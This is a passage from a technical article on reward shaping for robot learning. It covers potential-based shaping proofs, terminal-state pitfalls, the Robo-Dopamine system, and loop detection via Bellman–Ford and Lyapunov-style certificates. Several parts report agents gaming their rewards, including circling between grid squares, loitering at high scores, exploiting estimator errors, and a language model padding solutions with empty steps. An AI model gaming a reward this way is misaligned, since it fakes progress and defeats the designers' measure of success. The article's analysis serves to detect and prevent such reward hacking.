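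That is a little too strong as a general claim. If the robot in the example can finish safely, the plain difference gives a return of 0.76 for finishing and 0.4 for parking at B, so the robot has no reason to stagnate. Stagnation requires another condition, such as risk or a route to success that passes through low scores. Suppose the robot at B first had to drop to a state scored 0.1 and could finish only six steps after the drop. The return from B for finishing would be −0.5 + 0.9⁶ × 0.9, or about −0.02, while staying put would return 0. Staying would therefore be better even if success were guaranteed. Real tasks sometimes require a robot to undo something before it can finish, and a faithful score should fall when it does.

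### Why the potential-based form is neutral

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained both the circling bicycle and how to avoid it. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. To whatever reward r the task already has, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that a policy is optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r. Setting Φ = p gives the potential-based form in the table.

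The proof takes a few lines. Let an attempt pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) that the second bracket leaves over cancels against the third, and so on down the line. All that survives is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

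If the attempt never ends, the first term goes to 0 as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If the attempt ends in a terminal state (one where the task stops, such as success or an irreversible failure), the first term is 0 as long as Φ is 0 there. In both cases the sum is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. In the A–B example, that number is p(A) = 0.2.

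Since the whole ranking of policies stays the same, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, as Klassen points out. The robot also no longer gains by staying at B. With a success reward of 1, the risky attempt from B is worth q − 0.6, because the potential is 0 in both the finished and the dead state. Staying at B gives a reward of −0.06 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.6. Trying is better by q, so the robot should try however small its chance of success.

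The proof places almost no conditions on Φ. The score can climb with elapsed time while the block stands still, or jump around and fall in the middle of good work. A loop of L steps from s back to s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero or slightly negative for any score between 0 and 1. So even a badly non-monotone progress score creates no profitable loop in this form, and nobody has to show first that it satisfies a decrease condition. If the task's own reward r contains a profitable loop, that loop remains.

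Φ can depend on more than the current state. The terms still cancel as long as the number added when the robot arrives somewhere is the same number subtracted when it leaves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of their surroundings, since the terms cancel along every path regardless of what the agent can see. A score computed from the last few video frames would also meet this condition, though a delta model's separate predictions might not.

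*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not a potential difference of this kind may make a suboptimal policy optimal. It won't always do so. If the robot physically cannot get from B back to A, for example, it cannot collect the positive part of the change repeatedly by looping between them. But then somebody has to check facts about the robot and the task to know whether the reward is safe.

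### Where attempts end

The condition on terminal states is easy to violate with a progress score, since the natural score for a finished task is 1. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so a robot maximizing the shaped reward would choose the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. For a robot, the second state could be the end of a failed attempt that the estimator happens to score highly.

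Setting the potential to 0 at every ending fixes this, but it can leave very little reward for the last step. A robot that finishes from a state with p = 0.95 gets 1 for success and loses 0.95 through shaping, a net reward of 0.05. The total is right because the robot has already collected the rest as its score rose, but success barely stands out to a learner that looks only a few steps ahead.

Time limits can also reward loitering. Suppose a robot again loiters at B, but now γ = 0.99 and attempts stop after 100 steps. If the potential is still 0.6 when time runs out, the robot keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.6, or about 0.22, in reward that a final potential of 0 would have cancelled. Loitering then earns more than trying whenever q is below 0.22. Grześ fixes this by counting the potential as 0 wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit.

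Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential when an episode reaches its time limit, which is reasonable if the learning algorithm treats the limit as an interruption and estimates the rewards that would have followed. Their limit is 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the leftover potential, after discounting, is at most about 4% of the largest potential, and they accept this error. The error could be larger with a shorter limit or a discount factor closer to 1.

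The standard guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but many current methods update theirs during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. ProgAgent is one such method, because its push-back loss retrains the estimator on the policy's own attempts. If B scores 0.6 when the robot arrives and an update lowers it to 0.5 before the robot leaves, the robot keeps the difference as reward without having made progress. Bahrpeyma reports that the guarantee does extend to potentials that change over time, but for the scores to cancel, the amount subtracted when the robot leaves must use the score from when it arrived. A simple way to ensure this is to update the estimator only between attempts, provided the learner doesn't mix in old rewards from before the update.

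### What a poor score still costs

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't cover how long a learner takes to find it. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose table is initially filled in from the potential. A bad progress score therefore acts like a bad first guess, which the learner can correct only by collecting experience.

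Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the loss in performance in two small navigation tasks. An agent on a 9 × 9 grid must cross from one corner to the opposite one through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ends the attempt with no reward. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid and has no memory. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, with one based on the length of the shortest open path. They also tried the positive part of the change in straight-line distance. Each number below is the success rate averaged over training, for ten runs.

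| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Path potential | Positive part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |

All 20 runs failed with the positive-part reward, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Most runs learned the task when the same straight-line distances were used in the potential-based form.

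Straight-line distance is a non-monotone progress score for an agent that has walked up to the barrier in the wrong place, because the way to the opening may lead away from the goal. It did moderate harm here. With lava, it made no detectable difference to the success rate, though the uncertainty is large (the gap of 0.11 with the larger view could plausibly be anywhere from −0.39 to +0.16). With a wall and the smaller view, it clearly slowed learning. The path potential, which leads through the opening, helped a great deal in the lava task, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the way across.

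The result for the path potential with a wall and a 5 × 5 view is harder to explain. Three of the ten runs never learned, and their agents circled until time ran out, even though this reward makes circling no better than it was without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggested one plausible cause. Their potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, like a progress score minus 1, and a negative potential adds a small bonus for every idle step. Discounting cancels these bonuses exactly over a whole attempt, but PPO, the algorithm they used, also rescales rewards and relies on shorter-range estimates. In the failed runs, attempts that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

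To test this, they added 1 to the potential, which turns it into an ordinary progress score and gives idling a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, while all ten learned without shaping. So the idling bonus cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The result is small and exploratory, but it shows that removing the incentive to circle doesn't guarantee that a trained agent won't circle.

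The choice between p and p − 1 probably matters more for accidents. The potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, so a negative potential rewards the agent for stepping into lava. From halfway along, that reward is about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. By dying, the agent loses only its chance of success, which is small early in training. With the larger view, 53% of early training attempts ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58% and 19%. Using p would penalise stepping into lava, but it would also penalise the step into the goal. Using −V as the potential, with V = 1 − p as before, gives p − 1, the version that rewards accidents.

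The benefits may also be smaller on a more complex robot than the theory suggests. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the designer's choice of weights, which is still useful when changing the weights requires another training run.

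### Robo-Dopamine

Robo-Dopamine puts a learned score into the potential-based form and uses the resulting reward to train physical robots. Its estimator is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and it was trained on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. Annotators marked the key moments of each demonstration. Tan and colleagues placed the same number of sample points between each key moment and the next and numbered the points evenly from 0 to 1, so every stage counts for an equal share of the task.

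The model is a delta model with an unusual label, the hop. For a move forward, the hop is the gain in progress divided by the progress that remained. For a move backward, it is negative, and its size is the loss divided by the progress made so far. In the earlier example, moving from A to B gains 0.4 of the remaining 0.8, a hop of 0.5, and moving back loses 0.4 of the 0.6 made so far, a hop of about −0.67. The program recovers a score by applying each predicted hop to the previous score. A forward hop covers at most all the remaining distance and a backward hop undoes at most all the distance covered, so the score stays between 0 and 1 even when the predictions are poor. Adding up ordinary predicted differences can push the score outside that range.

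Small errors still build up over a long attempt. To limit this, the model makes two more progress estimates, one directly from the first image and one backwards from an image of the goal. The final score is the average of all three estimates, and the reward uses this score for both terms of the subtraction. So although Robo-Dopamine starts with a delta model, it gives each moment a score that can cancel in the way the theorem needs.

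For a new task, Tan and colleagues adjust the model on a single human demonstration and train a robot with the reward

success + γp(s′) − p(s).

On eight physical tasks, such as inserting a block and completing a circuit, robots trained with the progress reward succeeded in 95.2% of trials on average, compared with 68.0% for robots rewarded only for success. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. In simulation, the success rates were much closer, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the robots with the progress reward needed about 30% fewer attempts to reach most of that success rate.

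An ablation on three of the physical tasks better isolates the effect of the conversion. The full system succeeded in 85.0% of trials. Without the policy-invariant form, success fell to 41.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other component. Success was between 62.5% and 70.0% with only one of the three progress estimates, and 63.2% without the demonstration. Tan and colleagues report that robots without the policy-invariant form reached states that were good enough and stayed there, the loitering predicted by the arithmetic. They give a single average for each version, with no margin of error, but a gap of almost 44 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

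The system's main weakness is how it determines success for that reward. So that nobody has to watch the robot, the program declares the task complete as soon as the learned score reaches 0.95. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy for this success reward unchanged, even if the score is wrong. If the estimator gives 0.96 when the wrong drawer is open, the best policy may well be to open that drawer, and shaping won't change that. Using a camera to track a strip of red tape on the correct drawer would avoid this problem, because the success check would not depend on the progress score.

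Tan and colleagues observed that the estimate from the first image and the estimate from the goal image tend to disagree on unfamiliar images. They offer an optional safeguard that mostly keeps the previous score when this happens. This should block many accidental successes, but it won't catch a state that misleads both estimates in the same direction. When Tan and colleagues had the model sort 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, it got 167 right. Those recordings weren't chosen to fool the model, whereas a policy in training keeps returning to whatever the estimator wrongly accepts.

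## How to test a reward for profitable loops

Designers usually discover a profitable loop by training a policy and watching it repeat the loop. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this process, in which someone observes undesirable behaviour and then works out that the reward encourages it. Published driving rewards seem to contain no blatant loops, perhaps because designers had already found them by trial and error and removed them by tuning. Finding reward mistakes this way is slow with a physical robot. Designers can sometimes find the loop in the reward itself, before any training.

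Suppose a delta model scores moves between three drawer positions, A (nearly shut), B (a third open) and C (half open). These are not the A and B of the previous section. The model gives +0.3 for moving from A to B, +0.2 for B to C, and −0.4 for pushing the drawer back from C to A. Each score looks reasonable, but a full loop earns 0.1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating the loop forever from A is worth about 3.57. Suppose opening the drawer fully from C earns another 0.3 for progress and 1 for success. Going from A through B and C to fully open is then worth about 1.77, so the best policy never fully opens the drawer.

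Testing whether the model distinguishes progress from regress would not expose this. *PRM-as-a-Judge* includes such a test, RoboPulse, which has 1,800 pairs of moments taken from robot and human recordings. For each pair, a model must classify the later moment as closer to completion or further from it. The drawer model gets all three signs right, but the sizes of its estimates are wrong in a way that shows only when the estimates are added up.

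### The triple test

*PRM-as-a-Judge* also states the condition that the drawer model breaks. Write S(x, y) for the score of a change from x to y. The scores are additive if, for any three observations,

S(x, z) = S(x, y) + S(y, z).

Additive scores always come from a potential. For any fixed observation x₀, let Φ(x) = S(x₀, x). Additivity gives S(x₀, y) = S(x₀, x) + S(x, y), which rearranges to S(x, y) = Φ(y) − Φ(x). Conversely, differences of a potential are always additive, so a single triple that violates additivity rules out every potential. For the drawer, additivity requires a score of 0.5 from A to C. It also requires opposite scores for opposite moves, so the score from C to A would have to be −0.5, but the model gives −0.4.

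A violated triple does not always mean that a policy can gain reward by looping. If C to A scored −0.6, a lap would lose 0.1. The reverse lap, from A to C to B to A, would gain 0.1 if the model gave every reversed move the exact opposite score, but the robot would have to get from A to C without passing through B. Delta models also don't have to score reversed moves this way. A model that penalizes every setback slightly too much fails the triple test, but looping loses reward in both directions.

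Non-additive scores cause another problem, which *PRM-as-a-Judge* calls scale drift. If the model scores A to C at 0.4 when it compares them directly, but its scores for A to B and B to C add up to 0.5, then the reward for the same motion depends on the camera's frame rate.

The triple test compares arbitrary pairs of observations, including pairs that no single step connects. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a related test that uses only steps the robot can take. It compares two different two-step routes with the same start and end. If the reward is a potential difference, both routes have the same total discounted reward. Jenner and colleagues call any difference between the two totals curl. Zero curl everywhere proves that a potential exists, provided that any two steps out of one state can lead back to a shared state one step later. The drawer example doesn't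 meet this condition. Even if the robot may also wait at A, no two different two-step routes share both endpoints, so the curl test has nothing to compare and misses the profitable loop.

### Running totals

A common way to use a delta model is to add its scores into a running total P and compute the reward from P. By itself this changes nothing, because the change in P at each step is the delta. After a lap, P is 0.1 higher even though the drawer is back where it started.

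Capping P at 1 helps by limiting the total gain from the loop. If P starts at 0.2 in A, it rises to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after successive laps. After that, the cap cuts off the excess at C, and P returns to 0.6 on every lap. The robot gains 0.4 in total, however long it keeps going.

The potential-based form helps even without a cap. If the delta is d, the reward for a step is

γ(P + d) − P = γd − (1 − γ)P.

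The last term subtracts an amount that grows with the running score. Over an endless attempt, these subtractions cancel everything the robot gained by lapping, and the total is minus the starting value of P. This is the same cancellation as in the shaping theorem, and it holds even though P depends on history as well as the state.

Neither repair makes P accurate. On the fourth visit to C, the running score is 1.0 even though the drawer is only half open. A program that declares success at 0.95, as Robo-Dopamine's does, would end the attempt there and give the success reward, unless other estimates lowered the score.

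### Splitting a reward into two parts

The triple test gives a yes or a no. To measure how far a reward is from being a potential difference, one can look for the potential that fits it best and see what is left over. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward on a finite graph of states and transitions splits in exactly one way into a potential part and a remainder that circulates, in the sense that as much flows into each state as flows out. (With γ below 1, a discount factor enters this balance.) Without discounting, and with all transitions weighted equally, the drawer model splits like this:

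| Step | Delta score | Potential part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| B to C | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| C to A | −0.4 | −0.433 | 0.033 |
| One lap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The potential with the smallest sum of squared errors is 0 at A, 0.267 at B and 0.433 at C. The remainder spreads the lap's profit evenly over the three steps, so it does not locate the mistake, which could lie entirely in the score for C to A.

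An obvious fix is to give the robot only the potential part of the reward. No loop can then yield a net gain, but the repaired score may put states in the wrong order. Human comparisons of chatbot answers, which have the same mathematical structure, illustrate the problem. The usual reward model gives each answer one number and uses the difference between two answers' numbers to predict how strongly people will favour one over the other. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that such numbers can fit the preferences exactly if and only if the preference strengths, measured in log-odds, sum to zero around every cycle. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers, Xing found a cyclic part too large to be sampling noise.

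Fitting a reward model to such votes discards the cyclic part. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People favour the better answer in every pair, by 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C. When preferences are weak, the best fit puts A 8/3 units above C and B 10/3 units above C, so it wrongly ranks B above A. The same arithmetic applied to a delta model could make a real step forward count as a setback, even though the model had scored that step correctly.

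A more detailed model would not necessarily fit better either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the average squared sum around triples, suitably weighted, is a lower bound on the error of a single-number reward. A finer description of the answers loses less information, but it can also expose cycles that a coarser one had hidden.

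Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, compute a similar split from sampled transitions, with a neural network as the potential. They split temporal-difference errors, which measure how much an estimate of future reward has to change after each step. In a test on a ring of states, the remainder fell to numerical zero when the rewards were exact differences of the kind their method fits, and settled at a positive value after they altered the reward on one edge. The method doesn't need a list of all the states, which makes it attractive for robots with cameras.

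The size of that remainder is an unreliable sign of profitable loops, though. Zhang, Tang and Lan weight each transition by how often one particular policy makes it. If the current policy never pushes the drawer back from C to A, the data contain only A to B and B to C. A potential fits those two scores perfectly, so the remainder is zero even though a later policy could still exploit the loop. A remainder can also appear when no loop is profitable. In the undiscounted split, a penalty of 0.01 per step leaves a remainder, although every loop then loses reward. Noise and poor fits also increase the remainder. In Zhang, Tang and Lan's second test, with 50 states, it stayed above zero because the functions they used were too simple to represent the potential.

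The discount factor also needs care. Zhang, Tang and Lan fit u(s′) − γu(s), where u is their potential, while potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so their method can leave a remainder even for a harmless shaping reward. Jenner and colleagues use the shaping form, but for γ below 1 their split leaves no remainder in the bare drawer ring. That is correct in a sense, because a robot that can only go round has no better or worse policies to choose between. The remainder appears once the robot can also wait or finish.

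A complete reward should have a remainder that is not a potential difference. If it were purely a potential difference, every endless policy would earn the same from a given start, and the robot would have no reason to do anything. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes the potential part before measuring the distance between two rewards, because rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. The test should therefore split only the progress term and leave out the success bonus, which is meant to favour some policies over others.

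### An exact test for loops

Profit has a direction, and a test for it needs an inequality. Let r(s, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to s′, and suppose the robot has finitely many states. Without discounting, no loop has a positive total if and only if there is a function h with

r(s, s′) ≤ h(s) − h(s′)

for every transition the robot can make.

One direction follows from summing the inequality around any loop. Each state's h appears on the right once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right side sums to zero and the loop's total reward is at most zero.

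For the other direction, suppose no loop has a positive total reward. Define h(s) as the largest total reward the robot can collect along any path from s, including the option of stopping immediately for 0. This maximum exists because removing a loop from a path never lowers its total, so only paths without repeated states matter, and there are finitely many of those. Now consider a step from s to s′. The robot can take that step and then follow the best path from s′, for a total of r(s, s′) + h(s′). The best total from s is at least that much, so h(s) ≥ r(s, s′) + h(s′), which is the required inequality.

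The proof also suggests how to compute h. Initially, h is 0 for every state. Each sweep replaces h(s) with the largest value of r(s, s′) + h(s′) over the possible next states, if that is higher than h(s). This is the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm with the signs reversed. With n states, a path that repeats no state has at most n − 1 steps, so without a profitable loop the values settle within n − 1 sweeps. If sweep n still changes a value, a profitable loop exists and can be found by tracing the changes back.

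The table shows the drawer example twice, once with the original score and once with C to A corrected to −0.5. Each entry lists h at A, B and C.

| Sweep | C to A at −0.5 | C to A at −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |

On the left, the values have settled, and h = 0.5, 0.2, 0 satisfies all three inequalities with equality. On the right, sweep 3 raises h at C, and further sweeps would keep raising the values forever. C's new value came from A, A's came from B, and B's came from C, so the algorithm returns this loop as a counterexample.

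The algorithm runs quickly when someone can list the states. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid task, where a reward for getting closer made all 20 training runs fail, the agent occupies one of 81 squares and faces one of four directions, which gives at most 324 states. With three moves from each state (forward, left turn and right turn), the algorithm needs at most about 315,000 comparisons, which take a fraction of a second. Running it before training would have revealed the back-and-forth loop.

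If actions have random results, requiring the inequality to hold for every transition is stricter than necessary, because a loop that gains reward only after a lucky slip may lose reward on average. It is enough that, for each state and action, the average reward plus the average h afterwards is at most h before.

A reward can pass this test and still be a bad addition to the task reward. With C to A at −0.6, no loop has a positive total reward, but the excessive penalty might stop a robot from closing the drawer when the task requires it. Potential-based shaping avoids such effects for any task reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that no other added reward does, even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, as long as the robot might be able to choose among the remaining moves. A designer who only wants to prevent circling can accept many more rewards than one who wants to keep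 the best policies unchanged.

### What h has in common with a Lyapunov function

The condition can be rewritten as h(s′) ≤ h(s) − r(s, s′), which looks much like Lyapunov's. Whenever the robot earns reward, h must fall by at least that amount. h is a certificate when accompanied by a proof that the inequality holds on every transition. Unlike a Lyapunov function, this certificate covers everything the robot can physically do, so it stays valid when training changes the policy.

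But h certifies the reward, not the progress score. When the reward is the plain difference p(s′) − p(s), the function h = 1 − p, which is the V of the earlier sections, passes with equality on every step. This holds for any p, even one that scores the upper drawer as if it were the middle one. h may also rise on steps where the reward is negative. So h does not show that the robot reaches the goal, or that the score rises when the robot does well. It also does not rule out loitering, since waiting at a high score earns 0 under the plain difference, and the test allows 0.

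With discounting, the corresponding condition is r(s, s′) ≤ h(s) − γh(s′), which is far too easy to satisfy. If no step gives a reward above M, the constant h = M/(1 − γ) always works, because h − γh = M. Only the size of h therefore matters. If the robot can always stop and receive zero reward, the smallest h that works equals, at each state, the largest total discounted reward the robot can collect from there.

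A sensible discounted test compares the highest return the robot can get without ever finishing with the highest it can get by finishing. In the original drawer model at γ = 0.99, endless lapping from A has a discounted return of 3.57, while going straight to the end has 1.77. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.58 for lapping and 1.53 for going straight to the end. The loop therefore ruins training at γ = 0.99 but is harmless at γ = 0.9, at least for the best policy.

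If an h from the undiscounted test is never negative, the discounted rewards along any path total at most the value of h at the starting state, whatever γ is. For example, after the correction to −0.5, a robot that starts at A and never opens the drawer fully can collect at most 0.5 in progress reward, however long it keeps moving. A designer can use this limit when setting the success reward.

### The same idea in control theory

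Control theorists have studied functions like h since the 1970s, when Jan Willems founded a theory of how systems exchange energy with their surroundings. In this theory, a storage function assigns each state an amount of stored energy, which may never increase by more than the surroundings supplied. If reward is energy that the policy draws out, then h is a storage function. *Cyclo-dissipativity revisited* (2020) defines the available storage of a state as the most energy that the system can give out starting from that state, and the proof above constructed h in the same way.

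A system with a non-negative storage function is dissipative. David Hill and Peter Moylan introduced a weaker property, cyclo-dissipativity, which requires only that whenever the system returns to its starting state, the surroundings have put in at least as much energy as they got back. A profitable loop in a reward violates this property, as a perpetual motion machine would. *Classical Thermodynamics Revisited* (2020) notes that a storage function implies the property, because the stored energy cancels when the start and end are the same. The converse is harder to prove when there are infinitely many states, and usually requires that the system can get from some reference state to every other state and back.

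*Limits to Energy Conversion* (2020) explains that cyclo-dissipativity allows a storage function to be negative, while dissipativity requires one that is bounded from below. With finitely many states the two properties are equivalent, since adding a constant lifts any h above zero. They differ for the language model that padded its solutions with empty steps, because its text keeps growing and so never loops. If n is the number of steps written so far, h = −n satisfies the inequality, because no step earns more than 1, yet the model can collect unlimited reward. For tasks with unlimited states, a test should therefore require an h that is bounded from below, which rules out unlimited reward from padding as well as from loops.

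### Automating the check

The mathematics is old, but nobody seems to have published a tool that routinely applies it to the rewards people now train on. In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma listed this among the open problems of reward shaping, noting that language models write reward code faster than people can review it. Bahrpeyma proposes automated checks that a reward has potential-based form, handles terminal states correctly, and contains no profitable cycles. The review also recommends searching for counterexamples before deployment and comparing the reward with an independent measure of success throughout training.

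Terminal states need a separate check because a reward can favor the wrong ending without creating a loop. In Grześ's example, a robot prefers a worthless ending with a high potential to a good ending with a low one. The attempt ends there, so Bellman–Ford doesn't detect the problem. A program could check that the potential is treated as zero wherever an attempt can end, including at time limits.

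The check for potential-based form has to cover the training program as well as the formula. Bahrpeyma discusses a method by Müller and Kudenko that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences, updates it periodically and recomputes the rewards of stored steps. Müller and Kudenko argue that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma could not confirm this, because they do not specify whether the program refreshes both terms of each difference or only one. Refreshing only one would stop the terms from cancelling.

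A program could test the reward on logged attempts without a list of states. For each attempt, it would add up the discounted shaping rewards and compare the sum with γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. A mismatch would prove that the rewards were computed or recorded incorrectly, but a match would apply only to the logged attempts.

Finding loops is harder, because it requires knowing which transitions are possible. Generated reward code is probably the easiest place to start, because it often reads only a few simulator variables, such as the positions of a drawer and a gripper. A program could divide the range of those variables into cells, record which cells the simulator can move between, and run Bellman–Ford on the resulting graph. Coarse cells can produce false alarms, because a path may return to the same cell without returning to the same state. Replaying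 each suspected loop in the simulator would rule these out. Finding no loop proves less than finding one, unless somebody also bounds how much the reward can vary within a cell. A score computed from camera images has no such short list of variables to divide.

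## What a decrease condition would demand of a progress score

A decrease condition tests the progress score itself, whereas a reward can pass the test for profitable loops even when the score behind it is useless. Every version of the condition requires V = 1 − p, where p is the progress score, to decrease as the task advances, but the versions differ in which moves must decrease it.

| Version | Requirement at every state s short of the goal | Moves it covers |
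|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop decrease | V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s) | The one action that policy π takes |
| Control Lyapunov condition | V(f(s, a)) < V(s) for at least one action a | Whichever action lowers V most |
| Expected decrease | The average of V(s′) is below V(s) | All chance outcomes of an action, weighted by their odds |
| Ranking function | V(s) ≥ 0, and V(s′) < V(s) for every possible s′ | Every move the system can make |

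In computer science, a ranking function proves that a program's loop eventually stops. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ranking functions for 358 C programs and a symbolic verifier check them, which proved that 333 of the programs terminate. A robot in training can't have a ranking function, because it can usually undo its last move. If it can pull a drawer open and push it shut again, V would have to fall on both moves, which is impossible. The requirement makes sense only once a policy determines the robot's moves, and then it is nearly the same as closed-loop decrease.

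The remaining difference is that real numbers can fall forever without getting close to zero, which is why Li and colleagues restrict the values a ranking function may take. Progress scores of 0.4, 0.45, 0.475 and so on rise at every step but never pass 0.5. Lyapunov's theorem excludes this case by requiring V to be continuous, but convergence can still be very slow, so practical versions set a minimum decrease per step. If V falls by at least 0.01 per step, the task is over within 100 steps. A weaker version only requires that V never rise. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) states that under this condition a system that starts close to the goal stays close but need not reach it.

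### A proof for one policy

Closed-loop decrease rules out loops in one line. Suppose a policy leads from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, all short of the goal, and back to s₀. Then

V(s₀) > V(s₁) > … > V(s₀),

which is impossible. The argument doesn't mention the reward, so a certified policy never circles, even if circling would pay.

The proof also covers only that policy. In the two-state task used earlier, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.6, so V is 0.8 at A and 0.4 at B. A policy that goes from A to B and then finishes meets the condition everywhere. If one training update changes the action at B so that the robot returns to A, V alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. Each state's score is unchanged and the old proof is still correct for the old policy, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

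One response is to learn V alongside the policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* trains a function L of both state and action, and measures its change over a step as L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a), where π is the current policy. Old data remain usable because the action at s′ comes from the current policy. In simulated pendulum swing-up, the method reached the highest reward in the fewest training steps of the five algorithms compared. Its learned function violated the decrease condition less often than those of two rivals, but still did so along simulated trajectories after training. The function is therefore a training aid, and would be a certificate only if someone verified it after the last update. For Kushwaha and Biron, the open problem for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning is whether a certificate stays valid when a network only approximates it and the states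 the robot visits keep shifting.

### At least one good action everywhere

The control Lyapunov condition doesn't have this problem because it doesn't include the policy π. It depends only on the score, the goal, and what the robot can physically do. Training the policy changes none of these unless the estimator is retrained too, so a proof made before training would still hold afterwards. This makes the condition the closest match for a score that will be used as a reward.

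The decrease condition rules out false peaks, which are states short of the goal from which no action raises the score. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest next score, would stop at a false peak. Without false peaks, it can't stop before the goal. If the set of states is finite, it must also reach the goal, because every action it takes lowers V and so the robot never revisits a state.

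In the loitering example with a detour, B was a false peak. The robot had to drop from there to a state scored 0.1 before it could finish, and under the plain difference it did better by staying put. If that drop is the only way forward, the score fails the control Lyapunov condition at B. By the shaping theorem, the potential-based form still leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learner that looks only a few steps ahead may take a long time to find that policy.

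The decrease condition can also catch some cases where the robot opens the wrong drawer. Suppose the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, and the estimator gives 0.9. V is positive there, as it should be, but if every available action lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, the state violates the condition. If the score would rise as the robot opened the middle drawer too, the state satisfies the condition. This is reasonable, because a greedy policy would then complete the task.

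The decrease condition doesn't prevent a reward function from rewarding loops. Even if every state has a good action, a robot can still get more reward by going in circles if the conversion from score to reward ignores drops in the score. The region where the condition applies also has to exclude dead states, from which the robot can't reach the goal, such as those where the object has rolled out of reach. V can't keep decreasing forever among finitely many such states, so the condition must fail in at least one of them, however good the score.

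When outcomes are random, the natural decrease condition requires that some action lower V on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. If V is a supermartingale and never negative, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most its starting value divided by c. A robot that starts at V = 0.4 therefore has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching V = 1, the value for a lost object.

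The risky attempt from B succeeds with probability q and otherwise loses the object, so the average V afterwards is 1 − q. This version of the condition requires that average to be below 0.4, so q must be above 0.6, the same threshold at which a robot rewarded with the plain difference stops loitering. If p were exactly the robot's chance of success under the best policy, V would stay level on average and fail the strict condition. A score that estimates the chance of success, as Robometer's success output does, can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still give no expected reward for a correct step. A score that estimates the remaining work does not have this defect.

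### Why a perfect score would pass

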